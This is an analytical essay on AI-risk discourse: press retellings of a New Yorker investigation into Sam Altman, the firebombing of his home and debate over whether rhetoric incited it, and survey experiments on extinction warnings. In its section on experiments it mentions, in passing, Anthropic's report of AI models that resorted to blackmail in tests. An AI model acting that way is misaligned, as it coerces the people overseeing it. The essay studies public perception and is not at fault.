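Another premise of the headline is that one man may control the future. Someone who expects competitors or governments to limit Altman's power could reject that premise without having any opinion of his honesty. Honesty also wouldn't be enough to justify trust. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has been very candid about the risk of extinction, but Cal Newport is disturbed that Hubinger keeps working there anyway.

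Altman's own warnings about extinction are part of the evidence. In 2015 he wrote that a superhuman AI might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. Marantz says Altman recruited researchers by presenting himself as the person who could build the technology without killing everyone. By 2025 Altman was writing cheerfully about a "gentle singularity" and comparing the alignment problem to social media feeds that waste people's time. Marantz argues that Altman must have been lying either when he gave the earlier warnings or now.

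David Remnick, the editor of *The New Yorker*, suggested to Marantz that research might have made Altman less worried. Marantz replied that Altman doesn't give that explanation and has instead redefined the problem. Altman could still have changed his mind sincerely. thezvi thinks Altman generally emphasised the danger when that was useful and played it down when it wasn't, but probably stayed candid for longer than suited the business, which would mean the early warnings were not purely a sales pitch.

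### Headlines, lists and podcasts

Farrow summarised the investigation in an 11-part thread on X, and other outlets used the thread as well as the article. IBTimes UK relied on the thread for the allegation about the safety panel. By the evening of 6 April, Semafor had published a short summary that kept the reporters' phrase "alleged deceptions and manipulations".

Other outlets were less careful. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes Farrow asking whether the board was right, but begins by saying that the reporters concluded that Altman "frequently lied". Daring Fireball, whose author thinks badly of Altman, found no firm conclusion in the same article. Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report* usefully says in its headline that many of its sources are unnamed, but it then says that the board compiled a 70-page document after receiving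 Sutskever's memos. The 70 pages were Sutskever's memos, so Gizmodo makes one person's evidence look like two separate collections.

The quotation that spread most widely in headlines came from an unnamed board member, who called Altman "unconstrained by truth" and described "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving people. The plain word "sociopath" came from the programmer Aaron Swartz, who knew Altman from Y Combinator. Swartz died in 2013, before OpenAI existed, and a friend passed on what he had said. The headlines differ in what they do with these remarks:

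- Tom’s Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’*, a list of the article's "5 biggest revelations", keeps the "almost" but says that the remark referred to Altman's leadership style, which is vaguer and milder.
- Blaze Media's headline has a board member describing him as a "sociopath". The text mentions "current board members", although PetaPixel's *Investigation Raises Serious Concerns Over Sam Altman’s Trustworthiness* (2026) identifies the speaker as a former one. It also says that Altman "has yet to respond", despite all his answers in the article.
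- Landymore, in *Inside Sources Say Sam Altman Is a Sociopath*, a piece for the website Futurism, drops the "almost" and has several insiders making the claim. He does include a gentler view from a former director, Sue Yoon, who thinks Altman believes his own sales pitches and is no "Machiavellian villain".

Two retellings also present Amodei's private note as something he said to others. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* writes that Amodei "says" the sentence about Altman, as if he had given an interview. Landes, in *The Biggest Threat to OpenAI Might Be Sam Altman Himself*, writes that Amodei "told investigators", which sounds like testimony to an official inquiry. Both quote the same words, but a person has different reasons to be careful when writing to himself, attacking a competitor in the press, or testifying as a witness.

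Some retellings change who a remark is attributed to. IBTimes UK attributes a remark about Altman's habit of setting up constraints and then escaping them to "Daniel Kokotajlo Wainwright", apparently a merger of two former OpenAI researchers' names. ForkLog attributes a version of the same remark to a document. When the reporters asked to interview people working on "existential safety", an OpenAI representative said that was "not, like, a thing". Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeated the line on X but attributed it to "employees".

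On podcasts, Farrow and Marantz had room to restore some of the qualifications. On the radio, Farrow said that he did not come away seeing Altman as a villain, and that Altman often believes what he is saying at the time. In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a Lawfare podcast episode, the law professor Kate Klonick used the story to raise questions about fraud, safety and national security, and asked whether the law could change OpenAI's course. The episode titles were narrower than the conversations. Decoder's title, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, for example, again quotes the board member.

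Engagement figures are scarce. Slashdot's *Omissions, Deceptions, Lying. The New Yorker Asks*, a post made up of extracts, has 79 comments, and Gizmodo's article has 21. These counts don't measure how many people read the original or saw Farrow's thread, so they can't confirm that the retellings reached more people than the article did, though that seems likely.

### One allegation in four versions

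The strangest allegation in the article, the "countries plan", shows what a retelling can leave out. In 2017 Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, presented ways to avoid an AI arms race. According to several interviews and records from the time, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, proposed instead that OpenAI could raise money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war.

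Hedley told the reporters that nobody disputed the premise, which he summed up as "what if we sold it to Putin?" Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the aim was to create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would feel it had to pay because the others might. A junior researcher thought the idea was insane. Executives discussed it with at least one potential donor, then dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he wasn't serious about the idea.

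PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* is the most careful of the three retellings below, despite a flippant headline that compares the company to a video-game villain. It mentions the documents, notes that Clark now works for Anthropic, and gives OpenAI's response at length. The company called the description "ridiculous" and said people had only discussed ways to encourage cooperation between nations.

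Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* names the same people and keeps the most vivid quotations, but leaves out the documents, Clark's current employer and the denial. ForkLog describes the plan in two sentences and names nobody.

| Version | Who said it | How they knew | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | Hedley, Clark, a junior researcher and others | They worked there at the time, and records support them | Brockman says he wasn't serious |
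| PC Gamer | Hedley, Clark and a junior researcher | Hedley's presentation and the documents | OpenAI's answer, at length |
| Landymore | Hedley, Clark and a junior researcher | Their jobs at OpenAI, but no documents | None |
| ForkLog | Nobody named | Not explained | None |

The table compares separate summaries of one article, since these outlets didn't copy from one another in sequence. ForkLog's summary is the shortest but not the most sensational. It says only that executives "considered" the idea, and leaves out Putin and the word "insane". Landymore tells a better story and includes more names, but doesn't indicate that OpenAI disputes it.

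Altman's denials may be easy to leave out when the article is retold, because Farrow and Marantz often tell an episode as a continuous story and then add his answer in brackets, as in "(Altman doesn't remember this.)" Someone shortening the passage can delete the bracketed answer without rewriting anything else.

The reporters themselves simplified the plan when they talked about it. On the radio, Farrow described a plot to sell the next generation of AI to the highest international bidder. He said that people had "threatened to quit", which is stronger than the article's "talked about quitting". He also gave OpenAI's response that this was one of many ideas. But a listener could easily have missed that the discussions took place in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had no such technology to sell.

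The story had already circulated as gossip before The New Yorker's investigation. Futurism had reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, talked on a podcast about a plan to start a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. He gave no names and dated the plan only to "several years ago". Stories usually lose detail when retold, but the investigation added participants, records and a denial to this one.

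### For and against judging the person

The best reason to investigate Altman's character is how much depends on him. After his return in 2023, allies replaced the directors who had led the attempt to remove him. OpenAI's nonprofit now owns 26% of the company, and all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus asks whether readers would want Altman alone to decide whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

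The evidence also concerns specific conduct. Whether a safety panel approved a feature is a factual question, unlike whether Altman is a good person. False information can also prevent an otherwise sound institution from working. Toner complained in 2024 that inaccurate reports made it practically impossible for directors to know how well OpenAI's safety processes worked. Altman also invited people to judge him this way, since some early employees took pay cuts because they believed OpenAI's leaders were unusually responsible.

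But an institution that works only when its leader is honest is badly designed. Murati made a similar point when she told the reporters, "We need institutions worthy of the power they wield." McCauley heard about the release in India because an employee happened to stop her after a meeting. A rule requiring staff to report such incidents to directors would have been more reliable. Toner discovered the missing approvals because she asked for documents. If OpenAI had to send such documents to an outside regulator before every release, it would matter less whether Altman told the board the truth.

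Arguing about character also encourages opponents to supply scandal, as Altman's rivals did, and it affects how people read everything else the company publishes. On the day the article appeared, OpenAI released a paper proposing policies for superintelligence, including a public wealth fund. Fortune (2026) reported that a main question for readers was how much to trust OpenAI's motives. That question is sensible when judging whether the company will support its own proposals, especially when its president funds a super PAC that wants lighter regulation, but it has little bearing on whether a wealth fund is a good idea.

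Criticism of Altman's character is compatible with a broader concern about the power AI leaders hold. Marcus starts with Altman's character and ends by asking for outside review of his decisions. The podcast episode *Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on Sam Altman’s Trust Problem* begins with whether people can trust Altman and moves on to whether they should trust anyone with such power. According to Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future*, Farrow suggests that the real story is about more than one executive.

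The article includes plenty about institutions, but the retellings left some of it out. The five "revelations" in Tom's Guide do not include the unwritten report, the disputed vote or the nonprofit's reduced stake. ForkLog and Gizmodo mentioned the change to a for-profit company and the disbanded safety teams. A short version can therefore cover the institution, though a list of surprising facts about a famous man probably will not.

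### Whether opinions of Altman changed

Trust in Altman remained a subject for headlines, such as TechCrunch's *Who trusts Sam Altman?* (2026) on 13 May, but headlines reflect editors' interests rather than public opinion. The early May voter survey can't show whether public opinion changed either, because there is no earlier score to compare it with.

Commentators' reactions are not much help because those who wrote most about the article had usually made up their minds already. Marcus said it vindicated concerns he had been raising since at least 2024, and thezvi treated the answer to the headline's question as obvious.

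A good test would need the same pollster to ask about several AI executives before and after 6 April. Suppose Altman's net rating fell by 12 points while the average for the others fell by 9. Most of his fall would then probably reflect a worsening opinion of the industry in general, and the article could account for only about 3 points. Even those might be due to something else that happened to Altman that spring, such as the trial. Asking people whether they had heard of the investigation would help a little, but people who follow news about Altman probably already had stronger opinions of him.

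## The attack on Altman's home and the dispute over whether coverage incited it

Four days after *The New Yorker* published its investigation, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Altman suggested the article had made him less safe, while others blamed alarming talk about AI in general. The evidence for these two claims is quite different.

### The events and the court cases

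A Molotov cocktail hit Altman's property before dawn on Friday 10 April 2026, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate but injuring nobody. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Guards there said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) writes that surveillance footage appears to show Moreno-Gama at both places.

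Police found a three-part document on him. The first part says he had killed or tried to kill Altman and lists other AI executives and investors, according to Villalobos. The second part is about "our impending extinction", and the third is a letter to Altman.

The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists the state charges against Moreno-Gama as two counts of attempted murder and several arson and explosives offences. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) describes the second federal charge as possession of an unregistered gun, but the law cited in the complaint counts incendiary devices as firearms, so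 the charge seems to be about the Molotov cocktail. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), prosecutors will treat the case as domestic terrorism if they find that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, had already called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In June police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel, because they thought he might have had help.

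The two sides also disagree about the defendant's state of mind. Ward says the defendant was suffering from acute psychosis. In Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*, the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, says there was no evidence of mental illness and that he understood what he believed his mission to be. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which means treatment instead of prosecution. The defence was not pursuing diversion at that point, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. No court had convicted him as of the July hearing, and the federal charges were still pending in June.

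Early on Sunday 12 April, police responded to possible gunshots in Altman's neighbourhood. They arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026). OpenAI told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman and that there was no sign anyone had targeted his home. Calling it a second attack on him is therefore misleading.

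### What Altman wrote

On the afternoon of the firebombing, Altman published a blog post with a photograph of his husband and their young child. He wrote that he usually kept his family private, but hoped the picture might dissuade the next attacker, "no matter what they think about me."

TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes the disputed passage, in which Altman says that words have power too and that there was "an incendiary article about me a few days ago." He says someone told him on Thursday that the article came at a time of great anxiety about AI and made things more dangerous for him. He brushed this aside, but now thinks he "underestimated the power of words and narratives."

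In this passage, Altman passes on another person's view that the article raised the risk, and implies that he should have taken that view more seriously. He doesn't name the magazine or say that the article caused the attack. Some retellings made the claim stronger. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) says Altman believes that the attack "is tied to" the profile, and later refers to the article that "allegedly triggered the attack".

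Altman spent most of the post on other subjects. He apologised to people he had hurt, and admitted that he was conflict-averse and had handled the dispute with his former board badly. He compared the struggle to control advanced AI to Tolkien's ring of power, and said the answer was for no one to have the ring. He also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified and that much of the criticism of his industry came from "sincere concern", according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026). But he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" and to have "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally."

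Altman later wrote on X that "incendiary" had been a "bad word choice" after a "tough day". His post left it unclear whether he still thought the article had endangered him.

By Monday Jenkins was using the same word more broadly, asking the country at a news conference to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" in discussions of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Her complaint covered the whole debate, including warnings that may never mention Altman, while his had been about one article, which mostly examines whether he tells the truth.

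### Whether the article raised the danger

Under American law, speech counts as unprotected incitement only if the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. An article investigating a chief executive's honesty falls far short of that standard. But it can still raise the risk of violence, for example by making its subject better known and more widely disliked.

The main evidence for the claim is that the attack came four days after publication. But according to police records described in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), Moreno-Gama was in a San Francisco hotel on 6 April, the day the article appeared. He could have read it that morning and left Texas within hours, but more likely he had already planned the trip. The article might still have influenced his later decisions, such as when to attack or whom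 to target.

Villalobos doesn't mention the article, but this is only weak evidence that it played no part, because the complaint leaves out facts that weren't needed to justify an arrest. Drafts of the document and the date the suspect booked his journey would be more informative. If he named Altman as a target in a draft written before 6 April, the article can't have given him the idea.

His earlier writing also counts against the claim. Between January and March he published six long posts on the newsletter site Substack. In one of them, "A Eulogy for Man", he blamed the race towards dangerous AI on "a few insecure men at the top". He evidently blamed AI executives independently of *The New Yorker*'s coverage.

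### Whether extinction warnings raised it

The evidence that extinction warnings influenced him is much stronger. He wrote about extinction for months before the attack, and the document police found on him discusses it at length. In "A Eulogy for Man" he wrote admiringly of people willing to kill or die for their ideas.

About two years before the attack, he had joined the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. In early December 2025 he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. PauseAI says he posted 34 messages and had no other role in the group. It says none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators flagged one as ambiguous. According to Ward, he had publicly advocated peaceful measures.

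These writings suggest that fear of extinction shaped his choice of target, but they don't show that he would have been peaceful without it. He might have attacked someone else over a different fear, or harmed nobody, if Ward is right about the psychosis. But a diagnosis wouldn't make the warnings irrelevant, because an unwell person can still act on other people's ideas.

Some people have turned to violence over AI for reasons other than fear of extinction. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers".

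Casey Newton, a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, mentions that shooting in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Newton condemns the violence as morally wrong and useless, but objects that AI executives themselves spent a decade describing AI as a threat to human survival. Altman's own warnings go back to 2015. Newton doesn't see what de-escalating the rhetoric would mean when the same executives are more convinced than ever that AI capable of threatening human survival is coming.

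This is a fair reply to anyone who blames only journalists or campaigners, but it doesn't show that the rhetoric is harmless. If extinction warnings make violence more likely, Altman's own warnings may have contributed to the danger he was in, though he could still be right to ask for calm.

Campaign groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place" in the conversation about AI (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). PauseAI called violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for", and argued that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to address them.

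Newton makes a similar argument about OpenAI. He says people who believe that votes and laws can restrain AI companies will be less likely to turn to violence, yet OpenAI has lobbied against safety legislation in California and to weaken the European Union's AI Act. Moreno-Gama wrote in "A Eulogy for Man" that the choice to build dangerous AI had already been made for everyone, which gives Newton's argument some support. However, Moreno-Gama did have access to a peaceful campaign, though he may never have taken much part in it, since he averaged little more than one message a month on its server.

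### Research on rhetoric and violence

No experiment can ethically test whether a message makes people commit murder, so most researchers measure support for violence instead. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed Americans the same political advertisements with or without mild violent metaphors, such as talk of fighting for a cause. The metaphors increased support for violence against political leaders among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults.

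Support for violence is hard to measure, though. Sean Westwood and colleagues, in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), found that vague questions and inattentive respondents had inflated earlier estimates. Their median estimate was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in previous surveys. Very few people who express support ever attack anyone, and those few may respond to messages differently from the rest.

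In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when anti-refugee posts became more common on Facebook in Germany, crimes against refugees rose more in places where people used social media more. The link weakened during internet and Facebook outages, which suggests that the posts were part of the cause. This is good evidence that online messages can lead to violence, but these posts expressed hostility to a group of people. A warning about a machine that doesn't exist yet may work differently, particularly if it blames nobody.

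Research on lone attackers also bears on the argument between Jenkins and Ward. In *A False Dichotomy?* (2015), Emily Corner and Paul Gill found that mental illness was much more common among lone-actor terrorists than among members of terrorist groups. But lone actors with a mental illness were just as likely as those without one to prepare their attacks rationally. Signs of planning are therefore poor evidence that an attacker had no mental illness.

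None of this can establish what caused one attack, and we can learn little from one attack about the general effect of warnings. Suppose attacks on AI executives would average one every two years without extinction warnings, and the warnings double that rate to one a year. The chance of at least one attack in a given year would then be 39% without the warnings and 63% with them. Someone who thought it equally likely that the warnings double the rate or have no effect should, after a year with an attack, raise the probability that they double it only from 50% to about 62%.

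Threats are more common than attacks, so they would better test whether warnings raise the danger. AI companies' security teams presumably record threats and could publish weekly counts. If warnings do raise the danger, threats should have increased after Jacob Coxon's post spread in September 2026. Other AI news that month would complicate the comparison, but it could not easily explain a large jump within a day or two of the post spreading.

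### Wording a serious warning

If a warning is true, keeping quiet about it could lead to far more deaths than the occasional attack it might provoke, so it makes more sense to look for a safer way to state the same facts. Kalmoe's results suggest leaving out war metaphors, which can be done without making the warning less accurate.

Journalists may also help by explaining that the race between companies would continue under a different chief executive, so that readers don't think removing one man would end the danger. They can do this even in a story that accuses an executive of misleading the board.

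In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He meant that states should enforce an international agreement, and he rejects violence by individuals, but a short clip or headline can easily leave out that distinction. When a warning calls for force by governments, it is safer to state the distinction in the same sentence as the proposal.

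People who warn of extinction can also suggest lawful actions to those they frighten, such as writing to a legislator, and state how uncertain the timing is. Someone who believes that everyone will die next year, whatever the law does, has less reason to be patient. When Coxon and Evan Hubinger clarified that present models pose little risk, they may also have made the danger seem less immediate to anyone thinking of acting alone.

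No experiment seems to have tested these changes on extinction warnings, and the people most likely to commit violence would be the hardest to recruit for one. The documented responses to the attack mostly concern Moreno-Gama's conduct. PauseAI banned his account, and a moderator began deleting his messages but stopped after realising that investigators might need them. Discord, which hosts the server, also banned him. Public warnings in general didn't become noticeably milder, judging by Coxon's thread five months later.

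## Experiments on what warnings do to concern and action

Jacob Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September 2026, but the view count doesn't measure whether the post made anyone more worried. That depends on how worried the same people would have been without it, which nobody can observe directly, so good experiments estimate it from a comparison group.

### Why experiments need a comparison group

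People who choose to read about extinction differ from people who scroll past. They may already be more worried or know more about AI, so comparing the two groups wouldn't show the effect of reading. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read the warning or not. In a large sample, the two groups then start out with similar worries, ages and politics, so any later difference between them is probably due to the warning.

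A cheaper method is to question the same people before and after they read something. Without a comparison group, though, the measured change also includes the effect of everything else that happened in between. In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns to reduce existential risks, asked people which events could cause human extinction within a century, and about 7% mentioned AI. In a second survey in April 2023, about 12% mentioned it before they were given anything to read. ChatGPT had become famous in the meantime. If the Observatory had sent everyone a leaflet in January, the rise would have made it look effective even if it had no effect.

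A before-and-after comparison can mislead even when the session takes less than an hour. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly gave each person one of five packets of articles. One packet warned of AI's dangers, using excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, the *New York Times* report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of models that resorted to blackmail in tests. The other four explained how language models or recommendation systems work, in wording that made AI sound either human or mechanical. The table shows how strongly people agreed, on a five-point scale, with statements about humans losing control of AI.

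| Packet | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |
| Language models, human-like wording | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, mechanical wording | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, mechanical wording | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |

Compared with the average change in the other four groups, the warnings about catastrophe raised agreement with statements about losing control of AI by about 0.4 points. Agreement fell slightly in the warning group (first row), but it fell further in every other group, because the statements in the second survey were harder to agree with. Before reading, for example, people judged whether AI can influence opinions, and afterwards they judged whether humans may become unable to turn AI off. Hou and colleagues did not make this comparison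 between groups. They tested only the change within the warning group and counted the result as inconclusive.

The clearest result came from a question about AI's overall effect on society, asked in the same words both times. Opinions became 0.40 points less favourable among the 97 people who read the warnings and about 0.10 points more favourable in the other groups, a difference of half a point. Confidence in safety testing also fell. But the warnings did not change people's combined score for how far AI will replace human workers, so they didn't make people gloomier about everything to do with AI.

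Making AI sound human had little or no effect on any of these opinions. Readers seem to have responded more to the claim that AI is dangerous than to the choice of verbs, which supports the objection that many "framing" effects are really effects of content. However, the researchers dropped people who failed a reading test, including three of the 100 who read the warnings and 38 of the 200 who read one of the packets on language models. Removing people after they have read the text can make the groups less alike.

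### Early tests and a talk at Harvard

The Existential Risk Observatory's own tests of news items had no comparison group. In the first, it showed articles or videos to 500 American and Dutch participants. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The second, in April 2023, tested seven items, each on 50 Americans. On a scale from 0 to 10, concern rose least after a Fox News video, by 0.7 points, and most after items from CNN and *The Economist*, by 1.5 points.

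The Observatory also counted people as more aware of the risk if they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time. In the first test, 40% did. This measure ignores people who moved AI down their lists, so it can make a useless article look effective. Suppose an article has no effect, but 30% of readers answer a little differently the second time because they are unsure. If half of them move AI up, the article will seem to have raised awareness in 15% of its readers.

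Two essays in *Time* had very different effects in the Observatory's test, which casts doubt on its suggestion that items from trusted outlets worked better. After reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay, which argued for shutting down AI development, people raised their average estimate of extinction risk by 11 points. After the other essay they raised it by about 4, one of the smallest changes in the test. The Observatory published this result even though its director, Otto Barten, co-wrote that essay. Trust in *Time* can't explain the difference. The essays' content might, but with only 50 readers for each, the difference could also be due to chance.

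The Observatory wants the public to worry more about extinction, and Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, who ran a more recent test, have a similar interest. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, led the discussion and put counterarguments to him. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similarly severe, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most didn't change their estimates, while 29 raised them and six lowered them.

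The Harvard audience gave a 50% chance of catastrophe before the talk began, so it was not typical of the public. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Some of the audience may also have given a higher number to be polite after an hour with the author, although the survey was anonymous.

Kestin and Soares report that newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who said they had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. This is plausible, since newcomers have more to learn from an hour's discussion. But the researchers asked about previous knowledge only after the event. People who had just changed their minds may have been more inclined to say they had known little before, which would produce the same pattern.

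If more people wanted tickets than there were seats, the organisers of such a talk could run a proper experiment cheaply by allocating the seats by lottery and surveying both winners and losers a week later.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

The best evidence on the distraction hypothesis comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their predictions before collecting the data, so they couldn't quietly change a prediction to fit the results.

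Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions. Depending on the group, the five headlines were about existential threats, present problems such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. They were real headlines, rewritten with ChatGPT in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone similar. Participants then rated whether AI is capable of causing each kind of risk, how likely the risk is within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

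The table compares people who saw the extinction headlines with people who saw no headlines. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi needed the correction because they preregistered 69 hypotheses. Without the correction, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level even if all 69 effects were zero.

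| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
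| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The warnings raised answers by an average of 0.28 points, as their writers would hope. That is about the same as 28 in every 100 people moving up one step on the scale while the rest stayed where they were. In the June experiment, which repeated the question on a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points and no longer significant after the correction.

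If extinction warnings distracted people from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Five of the six estimates in the table were increases instead, though only one was clearly more than chance. The sixth, for impact in May, was a fall that just missed significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce that fall, and a plain average of the two results is a fall of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. The experiments therefore rule out a large distraction effect on this kind of question, but not a small one. The article's title is a little too confident about this, while its text more carefully reports no consistent evidence of systematic distraction.

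Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. Someone who took the question literally would presumably rate a catastrophe for humanity far above biased software, so many participants may have marked everything serious near the top of the scale. If so, the impact question would be a poor way to detect distraction.

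People can rate two risks as serious at once, but attention is often more limited. A newspaper has one front page, and a legislature may have time for only one AI bill in a session. Critics such as Natasha Lennard are partly complaining about editors, politicians and funders, so an experiment on readers can't refute them, though it rules out one way the distraction might happen. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes draws a suitably limited conclusion, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

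To test the rest of the hypothesis, a researcher could show an extinction warning to a random half of a group of legislators' staff or newspaper editors, then ask the whole group to divide a fixed number of hours among AI issues. Participants could then give more time to one issue only by taking it from another.

### A small experiment on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another, opened early in 2026. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* describes an experiment conducted soon afterwards with 170 Americans. About half, chosen at random, read a short article about this kind of network, and the rest read about AI applications centred on people. The first group saw AI as more of an existential threat and felt more anxious about AI in general. Most of the effect came from heavy AI users.

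The design is sound, but the sample is small. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. With two equal groups of 85, the smallest effect that meets this standard is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 / 85) ≈ 0.43 standard deviations

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ from the average, and on a five-point scale it is often about one point. If so, the effect Hoes and Gilardi found was under 0.3 standard deviations, and an experiment with 170 people would miss an effect of that size more than half the time.

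Small experiments also tend to overestimate the effects they find. With 170 people, an estimate has to reach about 0.30 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.15, any significant estimate in the right direction will be at least double the true effect.

The finding about heavy users is less certain still. If half the participants used AI heavily, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in the article's effect on heavy and light users only if it were about 0.86 standard deviations or more, which would be very large for a short article. The average effect may well be real, but testing whether heavy users explain it would require a much larger experiment.

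The article participants read described something that existed rather than giving a warning, and some of them apparently drew an alarming conclusion for themselves. Concrete examples may help in warnings too. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, an account of an experiment with short fictional stories written in 2023, suggests that vivid stories can raise concern, especially if they show how an AI failure affects a person.

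### Fear and hope

People who warn of a danger can also say that it is avoidable. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. All three articles explained that people might misuse powerful AI or lose control of it. One focused on the danger, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and one began with fear and ended with hope.

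The frightening article raised people's assessment of the risk most, followed by the mixed one. In the control group, 2% gave extinction risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. If the groups were equal in size, that is about six people compared with about 27.

The articles' effect on policy support depended on the policy. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article increased it most, though the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. The frightening article produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Both the frightening and the hopeful article made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about AI risk or talk about it within six months.

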